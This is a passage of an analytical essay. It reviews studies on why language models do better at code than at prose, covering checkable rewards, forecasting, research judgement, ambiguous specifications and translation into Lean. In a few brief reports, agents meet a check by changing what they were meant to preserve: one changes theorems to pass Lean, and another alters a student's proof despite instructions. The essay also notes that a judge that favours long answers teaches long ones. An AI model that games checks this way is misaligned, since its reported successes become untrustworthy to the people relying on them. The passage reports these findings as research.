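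The size of the gain depends on the kind of problem. On very hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, running code raised accuracy from 17% to 70%. The Python installation included an optimisation library, so a model could sometimes succeed by calling software that experts had written. This advantage of code has little to do with how well the model understands programs.

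Ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks, scored 0% with every method. These models can surely write a program that sorts a list, so I suspect the zeros come from how the test asked for or marked the answers. Leaving those tasks out would raise all three scores by about a tenth without changing the pattern.

All six models were modest ones. Tong and colleagues also tried two stronger models on 350 problems:

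| Model | Prose | Code worked through in text | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern with a smaller gain. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are too incomplete to show whether it is an exception. It scored 21 points higher with code worked through in text than with prose, but more than half of its attempts with code are missing, so the two percentages have different denominators. If the missing attempts were mostly on hard problems, the comparison is unfair. The study also doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

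Tong and colleagues offer two further arguments that code loses nothing compared with prose. The first is a proof for a simplified mathematical model, but they assume that prose contains everything code does plus irrelevant variation in wording, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The second is an experiment in which they translated the models' code back into prose and gave it to the models as a hint. The hint helped about as much as the models' own prose reasoning, with no significant difference. In a further check with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translated version scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower in every setting they tried.

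The result bears on step 4 of the argument, that learning from text should go further for code than for prose. If these models had learned to follow programs better than they follow ordinary explanations, the second method should have beaten the first. Tests with altered rules had already suggested that models' understanding of what programs do is uneven. A strictly text-only model cannot call an interpreter, so it would get none of the 31 points.

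### Code on language tasks

Python suits problems with exact answers, but it is less obvious how running code could help someone understand a story. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called CodeAdapt. The model alternates between prose and Python, and gets the output of its code after each step. Its prompt also includes two worked examples. To find them, the system tries five training problems several times, then keeps the solutions that are most useful as examples for the other problems.

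Three of their eight tasks involve language. One is a reading-comprehension test about where objects are in a story. Another asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible, and the third is correcting typing errors. The table averages the scores on the three tasks:

| Model | On its own | With Python | With Python and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5 | 65.7 | 78.8 |
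| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 70.5 | 54.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 53.2 | 47.7 | 67.4 |

Access to Python alone made three of the four models worse. With worked examples added, three of the four did much better than they had with neither Python nor examples, and Qwen 3 did about the same. So code can help on language tasks, but the models needed to be shown how to use it, and some of the gain may come from the examples rather than the code.

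The gains were also smallest on the story questions, the task most like ordinary reading. There, the improvement over the model alone ranged from 2.6 to 14.4 points, and with only 59 questions, 3 points is about two answers. A program can help more with the other two tasks, for instance by comparing strings to find what has changed in a corrected text.

Code seems to have been most useful for checking. In an example from one of the instruction-following tasks, the model had to write a paragraph of four sentences that end with particular words. It wrote the draft itself, used Python only to test the endings, found a mistake and corrected it. On that benchmark, DeepSeek V3 scored 33.3 on its own, 54.9 with Python, and 77.9 with both Python and the examples.

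Zhang and colleagues also compared each model with a counterpart trained to reason at length, mostly on problems with checkable answers. This training greatly improved scores on puzzles and mathematics but not on the language tasks. DeepSeek R1, the counterpart of V3, averaged 80.5 on the three formal tasks, compared with 35.8 for V3. On the three language tasks, R1 scored 59.3 and V3 scored 60.5.

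### How much work models can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

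The horizon was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year instead of a little over threefold.

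The exact time horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's older set had few very long tasks, and that METR had estimated, not measured, the human time for many of these. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. The best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks, but this doesn't mean that progress slowed, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and even in software the measured horizon depends on the tasks.

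These horizons alone can't show that models do better on software than on prose, because METR has no equivalent series for lawyers or editors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR added that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

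Scoring philosophical arguments is prose work, so that result supports the claim. But designing a test for an AI system is closer to software and usually involves writing code. The models' failure there suggests that the important difference may not be between code and prose.

Other evaluations cover office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of work, which includes filling in forms and updating customer records, is neither programming nor writing, and there is no obvious way to compare 72.6% with 27 hours.

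### Why scores from different fields don't line up

Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long. Then a model with a time horizon of h hours succeeds on a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). Imagine one model that is four times better at software than at drafting contracts, as measured by time horizon:

| Field | Time horizon | Length of the test's tasks | Score |
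|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | 64 hours | 20% |
| Drafting contracts | 4 hours | 1 hour | 80% |

A percentage on one test can't be compared with a percentage on another, because test designers choose how hard to make their questions and often drop the ones that models already answer easily. The model's much higher score on contracts therefore doesn't show that it was much better at them.

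Time horizons avoid this problem but have others. They depend on who METR timed, because slower people would make every task count as longer and every model look better. They also require a clear line between success and failure. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, though it may pass and still be badly written. For a contract or an essay, someone has to decide what counts as a pass, and a strict editor would give the same model a much shorter horizon than a lenient one.

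The choice of tasks can also hide a difference between fields. A researcher who wants to mark prose reliably will tend to pick tasks like correcting typing errors and leave out ones like judging whether an argument is good. The prose tasks in a benchmark are then the ones most like coding tasks.

Comparing models with people on the same tasks is probably the best available way to compare their performance on code and prose. In METR's results, models matched or beat skilled people at coding but fell short of them at scoring philosophical arguments. However, skilled people are a looser standard in philosophy, where experts often disagree about which arguments are good. A better test would time people on software and prose tasks of equal length, and have experts mark the work in both fields without knowing whether a person or a model did it.

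## Whether checkable answers explain the advantage

The main rival explanation for models' strength in code is that they get far more practice at it, because a computer can run a program and check the result in seconds. Nobody can mark thousands of essays that quickly.

### Tasks a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that the best clue to whether a neural network will take over a task is whether a machine can score the result. In the 1980s, he says, the best clue to whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. A neural network must be able to start a task afresh, make a great many attempts and get an automatic score for each one. If a task doesn't allow this, the model's skill has to come from imitation or from whatever carries over from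 other tasks. Karpathy expects fast progress on mathematics, code and puzzles with right answers, and slower progress on creative work, strategic work and anything that needs context and common sense.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay, however, may take longer than writing it. People can also make checking easier in advance. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is slow, but once a programmer has written good test cases, a computer can check any number of solutions.

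Wei's "law" holds that a task is easier to train a model on the more checkable it is. He lists five conditions:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking one answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers by quality.

Code with tests meets the first four. It often fails the last because a program either passes or doesn't, but Wei points out that developers can average the results over many problems.

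Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check, which is harder to accept. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed factor of a 600-digit number with one division, yet a model that practised by guessing factors would learn nothing, because every wrong guess scores zero. Wei also notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he grants that a benchmark whose answers were hard to check would struggle to become popular, so this record partly reflects which benchmarks people use.

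### One step of training

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes training on automatically checkable rewards as the main new stage that developers added in 2025. This training is a form of reinforcement learning, like training on human ratings, but a program supplies the rating.

Suppose the task is to write a function `median` that returns the middle value of a list of numbers. In a quarter of its attempts the model remembers to sort the list first. Otherwise it takes whichever number happens to stand in the middle. The developers have one test, `assert median([9, 1, 5]) == 5`. A training step then goes like this:

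1. The model writes eight answers. On average, two of them sort the list.
2. A computer runs the test on each answer. The two that sort the list return 5 and pass, and the other six return 1 and fail.
3. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The training procedure subtracts the average, which leaves +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the answers with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the scores.

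Suppose the model has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of sorting the list. If p is the probability of sorting, increasing the log-odds raises the log-probability of each sorting answer at a rate of 1 − p and lowers that of each other answer at a rate of p. Multiplying each answer's rate by its score and adding the results gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.5, an average of 0.1875 per answer, which equals p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.1875 and the probability of sorting goes from 25% to 28.7%. After 18 such steps it passes 90%. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one sets the probability of sorting, but the procedure still pushes the model towards sorting.

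If the model never sorts the list, all eight answers score zero, the average is also zero, and the model doesn't change. If it sorts once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of steps include a success to learn from. Practice therefore mostly strengthens something the model can already do occasionally, so what it read in pretraining still matters. The test matters as much, because if the developers had used an already sorted list, as in `assert median([1, 5, 9]) == 5`, all eight answers would have passed and the model would have learned nothing.

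Wei's condition that the verdict should follow quality can also be quantified. If a check is right a fraction q of the time and errs at random, the average difference in score between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 2q − 1. A model therefore learns from a check that is right 60% of the time at one-fifth of the speed. Systematic errors are worse, because if the marker favors long answers, for example, the model learns to write long ones.

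### Where the two explanations part

Code is checkable partly because programming languages have fixed rules. The test on `median` gives the same result every time because Python's rules determine what the function returns. This also fits the finding by Tong and colleagues that models gained far more from having a computer run their code than from reasoning in code. Ordinary code has both a fixed meaning and an easy check, so models' success with it can't show which one matters.

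The properties do come apart elsewhere. A program's text and input settle whether it will ever finish running, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. In the other direction, no text settles who will win next year's election, yet anyone can check a prediction the day after. So tasks can be sorted by two questions, namely whether the text and some stated rules fix the answer (in the earlier terms, whether the conditional entropy of the answer is zero) and whether a cheap, reliable check exists:

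| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text and rules fix the result | code that has to pass tests | code that a project's maintainers have to accept |
| Text leaves the result open | forecasts of world events | judgements of research proposals |

Models should do well across the top row if fixed meaning explains the advantage, and down the left-hand column if checkability does. The top-left case, already familiar from METR's time horizons, fits both explanations.

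### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

METR has twice had people judge such code. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a wide margin of error. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. They estimated that even the ones that passed the tests would take a person another 26 minutes to fix.

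| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Four submissions is a very small sample (25% is one submission), but passing the tests seems to have little to do with the other four problems. Standard tools can check formatting in seconds, so it evidently isn't enough for a problem to be checkable. Someone also has to include the check in training, or at least tell the agent to run it.

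METR (2026) repeated the comparison more carefully. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counts 68% as a full score, and a model whose changes they approve 34% of the time gets 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

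The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. It therefore doesn't claim that models are unable to satisfy maintainers. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that this sometimes happens with tests taken from real projects, because a programmer wrote them to confirm one particular change. But in METR's small check of 27 problems where a test had rejected a change, the maintainers would have accepted it in only one.

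This is good evidence for the checkability explanation, because everything being judged is code. But the table's top-right cell is less clear-cut than it looks, because the text fixes what a program does, while no rule of Python fixes whether it is easy to read or suits the rest of the project. A defender of step 3 can fairly reply that the models did worst on the qualities that the rules don't settle. The maintainers also turned down a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted, which suggests that the standards for these qualities are loose.

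### Forecasting events

Forecasting is a better test, because no rules at all fix the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and runs AI forecasting programs against a team of ten professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots in six rounds:

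| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

If these are the logarithmic points Metaculus normally uses to compare forecasters, a lead of 20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 means about 0.26% more. The smaller lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

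The fall from 20 to 0.26 starts at the bots' worst round, and each round had different questions, so the bots' improvement was probably less sudden than it looks. The professionals also keep a small advantage as individuals. Four of the ten outscored every single bot in the summer round, but the professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records, reached a similar view in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

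This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need a text that fixes the answer. Forecasting depends on prose, background knowledge and judgement about people, which are roughly the things LeCun expects language models to be bad at. The result is weaker evidence that checkability was the cause. A new question can take months to resolve, so it fails Wei's condition that checking should take seconds. Developers can instead practise on questions whose answers came out after a model's training text ends, but Wilson's results don't show whether anyone did. General improvement in the models, or better searching for recent news, could also have closed the gap. Question writers also try to remove ambiguity by giving exact dates and sources, so the bots have to deal with an unknown future but not vague wording.

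### Judging research

The bottom-right cell concerns choosing which research to do. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models would prefer the same ones. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, kept only the scores the researchers felt strongly confident about, and dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

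The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of 92 pairs, or about 55, where guessing would average 46. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. The failures may be concentrated in pairs where both proposals answer the same research question. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly they answer it. They think that future models could close the gap with researchers.

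Models do much better at research when their work gets a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small models. Public benchmarks already measure these faults. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI development while a separate program wrote all the code, so coding skill wouldn't affect the result. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

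So the best models beat experts at one kind of research judgement and do barely better than chance at another, although all three studies are about AI research. In the easier kind, a model can try something, look at the score and try again, whereas on TASTE it has to decide in advance without running anything. Political science seems to have a similar divide. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

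### Why the comparison isn't an experiment

The results in the table's left-hand column are better, as we would expect if checkability explained the advantage. But the four cases also involve different models from different years, and each measures success against a different group of people. Results such as "level with ten professional forecasters" and "60% agreement with safety researchers" therefore can't be compared on a single scale.

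Other causes could produce the same pattern. Companies have put a lot of effort into code, which they sell and which their own staff use all day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a recent speed-up in several measures and found it in three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that developers deliberately targeted both fields and that both are easy to check automatically, so the effects of the two causes are hard to separate. But progress hasn't sped up in the same way on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that models have to code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that setup, though it has little early data to compare with. If that is right, models don't improve quickly even at easily checked code with a fixed meaning until somebody trains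 them for it.

Effort and checkability reinforce each other, since companies will spend more where training works. The amount of data is a less promising explanation, because the web holds far more prose than code. But code does contain an unusual amount of text that comes with its own answers, such as assertions and error messages.

Part of any gap between checkable and open-ended tasks also comes from measurement. Researchers can follow progress on checkable tasks week by week, but they might miss progress on essays or strategy for a long time because it is hard to score.

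Separating the causes would require an experiment that changes only the check. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same Python problems with the same number of attempts, scoring one copy's programs with tests and the other's by a reader's general impression. The code's meaning would be equally fixed for both, so any difference in the results would come from the check.

### Marking prose with a rubric

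Developers have already tried something similar with prose. They write a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain, and a second model scores each answer against it. The total score becomes the reward in the training step described above. In its 2025 update, METR described how well model judges can replace automatic checks as an important question. If they work well, the gap between tests and human reviewers is less likely to be a lasting barrier.

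*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, tried the method on questions in medicine and science. A strong model wrote a separate list of criteria for each question, and a judge marked the answers against it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the trained model did up to about 30% better, in relative terms, than one trained with the same judge giving a single overall mark. So a more precise check led to better prose with the same questions, as Wei and Karpathy would expect. But HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, so the trained model was tested on much the same skill it had practised.

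Training on a rubric improves only the qualities its judge can recognise. For example, a letter declining a wedding invitation might earn one point each for thanking the hosts, giving a reason, staying under 150 words and sounding warm. If the judge always scores the first three correctly but can only guess about warmth, a letter that meets those three averages 3.5 points whether it is warm or cold, while a warm letter that leaves out the reason averages 2.5. Training on these scores will produce short, polite letters with reasons in them, but it won't make them any warmer.

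Some qualities are harder to train for than warmth, because people don't agree on them either. If the best model judge of research proposals is right 60% of the time, a reward based on its verdicts would be one-fifth as strong as a perfect one, even if its mistakes were random. The pairs of proposals from the same question suggest that its mistakes aren't random. A model trained on that reward might get very good at proposing research that answers the question directly but isn't worth doing.

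## How ambiguity returns when a request becomes a program

Tests and rubrics check an answer against what somebody wrote down, and people often don't write down everything they want. Step 3 of the argument, that a program's text and the rules of its language determine what the program does, applies only once the program exists. Before that, someone has to put what they want into words, and a programmer or a model has to turn those words into code.

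A specification describes what a program is supposed to do. It can be a sentence of English, a set of tests or a formal statement that a computer can check. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a formal specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier checks code only against its specification, so it would approve this program. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

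### Eight ways to sort four customers

Suppose a shop owner asks for a program to "sort the customers by name". Her file lists four customers in this order, and someone has typed Ian's name without a capital:

| Customer number | First name | Surname |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maria | Lopez |
| 7 | Maria | Lopez |
| 3 | Tom | de Vries |
| 9 | ian | Young |

The request leaves three choices open. The program can sort by surname or by first name. It can ignore capitals, or put every capital letter before every small one, as many programming languages do by default. It can also leave customers with the same name in the file's order, or put the lower customer number first. Each combination gives a different list:

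| Sort by | Capitals | Same name: file order | Same name: lower number first |
|---|---|---|---|
| surname | ignored | 3, 12, 7, 9 | 3, 7, 12, 9 |
| surname | before small letters | 12, 7, 9, 3 | 7, 12, 9, 3 |
| first name | ignored | 9, 12, 7, 3 | 9, 7, 12, 3 |
| first name | before small letters | 12, 7, 3, 9 | 7, 12, 3, 9 |

All eight programs sort the customers by name. If the owner is equally likely to want any of them, someone who has only her request needs another log₂(8) = 3 bits of information to identify the one she wants.

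In Python, a programmer might write `sorted(customers, key=lambda c: c.surname)`. This line settles all three choices, although the programmer may have thought only about the first. Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones and keeps the file's order for equal names, so the result is always 12, 7, 9, 3. Tom de Vries comes last, after Young, which the owner probably didn't want. The program's result is fully determined, even though her request left 3 bits of uncertainty about what she wanted.

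The missing bits can come from several places:

- **Existing code.** If another page of the shop's software already lists customers by surname and ignores capitals, following it supplies 2 bits.
- **A test.** An assertion that the result is 3, 7, 12, 9 supplies all 3 bits, because only one of the eight programs passes. A test with two customers called Ann Brown and Zoe Clark supplies none, because all eight put Ann first.
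- **A question.** "Surname or first name?" supplies 1 bit, and two more such questions supply the rest.

The owner may never have thought about customers with the same name. In that case she has no intended meaning for a listener to recover, and she has to choose one when asked.

Some choices are also much more common than others. Suppose nine in ten owners want the same answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent. The request then leaves about 1.4 bits of uncertainty, and a program that makes the usual choices satisfies 73% of owners (0.9³) without clarification. Larger requests leave more uncertainty, and with 20 such choices the usual program would satisfy only 12%.

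### Requirements that nobody states

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a request as ambiguous if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one input. They rewrote short Python exercises so that each had a second reading. One exercise is to write a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 5.

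Each model wrote five programs per request. On one set of exercises, two of GPT-4's programs for the same request behaved differently 14% of the time with the original wording and 28% of the time with the ambiguous wording. The ambiguous wording also lowered the models' test pass rate by about 7 percentage points on average, but the tests accept only the original meaning, so a program that followed the other reading counted as a failure. When asked whether a request was ambiguous, the models gave false alarms about half the time. The models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so these rates are out of date.

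Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the instructions that developers write once and then use for every customer. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, should mention visa rules to people going abroad. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked how often the model's answers met all of them.

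In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models did this most often for format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and least often for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when a requirement was unstated.

When a developer moved to a newer version of a model, accuracy was also almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Developers can't solve this by stating every requirement, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. Newer models probably handle long lists better.

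### Letting the model ask

People usually clarify a vague request by asking questions. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how much this helps software agents. They had a model replace the description of each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with a vague summary. An agent received the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question another model, which had the full description and acted as the user.

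Asking questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% relative to using the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the score it got with the full description. The older model DeepSeek-V2 reached 59%.

In that test the researchers told the agents to ask. In another, they gave the agents both full and vague descriptions and let them decide whether to ask. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the vague descriptions and 8% of the full ones. When the instruction stressed that questions were critical to success, it asked questions about 82% of the vague descriptions and 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves about as many of these problems as Claude Sonnet 4 when it has the full description, never asked anything.

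The researchers also note that real vague reports contain more technical detail, including error messages and code, than the summaries their model wrote. The model had been told to leave out whatever an agent would need to solve the problem, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much is missing from an ordinary request.

Some questions are a waste of time because the user can't answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model only to ask questions, then passed the answers to a separate coding agent. They compared it with GPT-5 on 250 incomplete problem reports:

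| What the coding agent received | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| the incomplete report | 22.4% | none |
| the report and answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| the report and answers to the trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| the full report | 41.6% | none |

The missing information lowered the agent's success rate by 19.2 percentage points, and the trained model's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or three-quarters. But the agent failed on more than half of the problems even with the full report, so missing information wasn't its main difficulty.

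Training rewarded the model for asking about things a user would know. Most users can share an error message, but few can describe the order in which a program runs its parts. Without that reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions.

Timing matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from a task and supplied it at a chosen point while the agent worked. In one set of short tasks, the missing piece was sometimes the goal itself. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

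| When the agent learned the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| from the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| never | 40% |

These tasks took 6 to 20 steps, so 10% of the way through is the first or second step. An agent that learns the goal after that has already built the wrong thing. Learning late about the input data, such as which file to use, did less damage, perhaps because an agent can sometimes find it by looking around. The samples were small, with at most 28 cases for each kind of information.

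In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the first test's results apply here, most of those questions came too late to make up for a missing goal.

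Training can improve how agents decide when to ask for clarification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. For the shop owner, "Surname or first name?" meets that standard, while "Can you tell me more?" may not. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to judge when a question is worth asking, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It chose correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

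### Translating words into formal notation

A model sometimes loses information when it translates a request into a program, even if the request contains everything needed. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) gave six models problems such as finding a meeting time that fits several calendars. Each model either answered directly or translated the problem into a program to find the answer. Some of the programs called a solver, which searches for values that satisfy every condition it receives.

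Translating problems into programs was less accurate than answering directly in about two-thirds of the 24 combinations of model and problem type. Translation should have been easier, since the model had to write each condition down only once and the computer did the searching. Its accuracy also fell as problems grew. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy on the problems with the most conditions was less than half of that on the problems with the fewest.

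In most of the errors of meaning, the model stated a condition wrongly, such as giving the wrong hours for a meeting. A solver can't detect these errors, because it has only the translated conditions and will return a plan that satisfies them. Small error rates add up over many conditions, as they do when a model works through a long program by hand. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The problems weren't ambiguous, so the models failed to use information that was in the text.

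Mathematicians write more precisely than most people, but they also leave things out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) A correct version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, has to state that the set isn't empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. The English sentence omits this because its readers take it for granted.

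Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often such translations go wrong by having models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it matches the textbook's meaning. The researchers' own agent, which used GPT-5.2 and could revise its work after error messages, produced statements that Lean accepted in 87.2% of cases, but two model judges agreed that the meaning was right in only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap as real errors.

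Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more statements that Lean accepted, but the judges found that nearly half of the additional ones had the wrong meaning. The agent had corrected the errors Lean reported, sometimes by changing the theorem.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem with students' proofs. The system translates each step of a proof into Lean, and experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones to be unfaithful. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean wouldn't accept the step as written, so the system corrected the mistake it was supposed to find, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning.

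The newest models do much better on textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements in one try each. A GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of the translations from each model, compared with 21% of GPT-5.2's own one-try translations. The judge rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted, but two stronger models reviewed these and classified only 4 as real errors. Human reviewers had agreed with about 96% of the acceptances they checked for earlier systems, so a few of the accepted translations may also be wrong. Even so, the gap had mostly closed for this kind of text.

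Specifications for programs are harder to assess, because code can pass verification against a wrong one. Amster and colleagues' test set includes 182 faulty pairs of an English request and a formal specification, and the verifier approves the code in every one. The designers chose faults that would pass, so the set doesn't measure how often models make such errors, but it shows that a proof doesn't protect against them.

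Their remedy is to have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. The first model doesn't see the request because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the specification describes sorting. The method was right about 88% to 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model shown both the request and the specification. In a variant of the method, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

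Existing code can supply missing bits, as the shop's other page did, but a model can also copy its mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for programs that contained errors. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the written requirement for only about a quarter of those programs, and they were more often misled by the faulty code than too lenient.

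### How much ambiguity is left in practice

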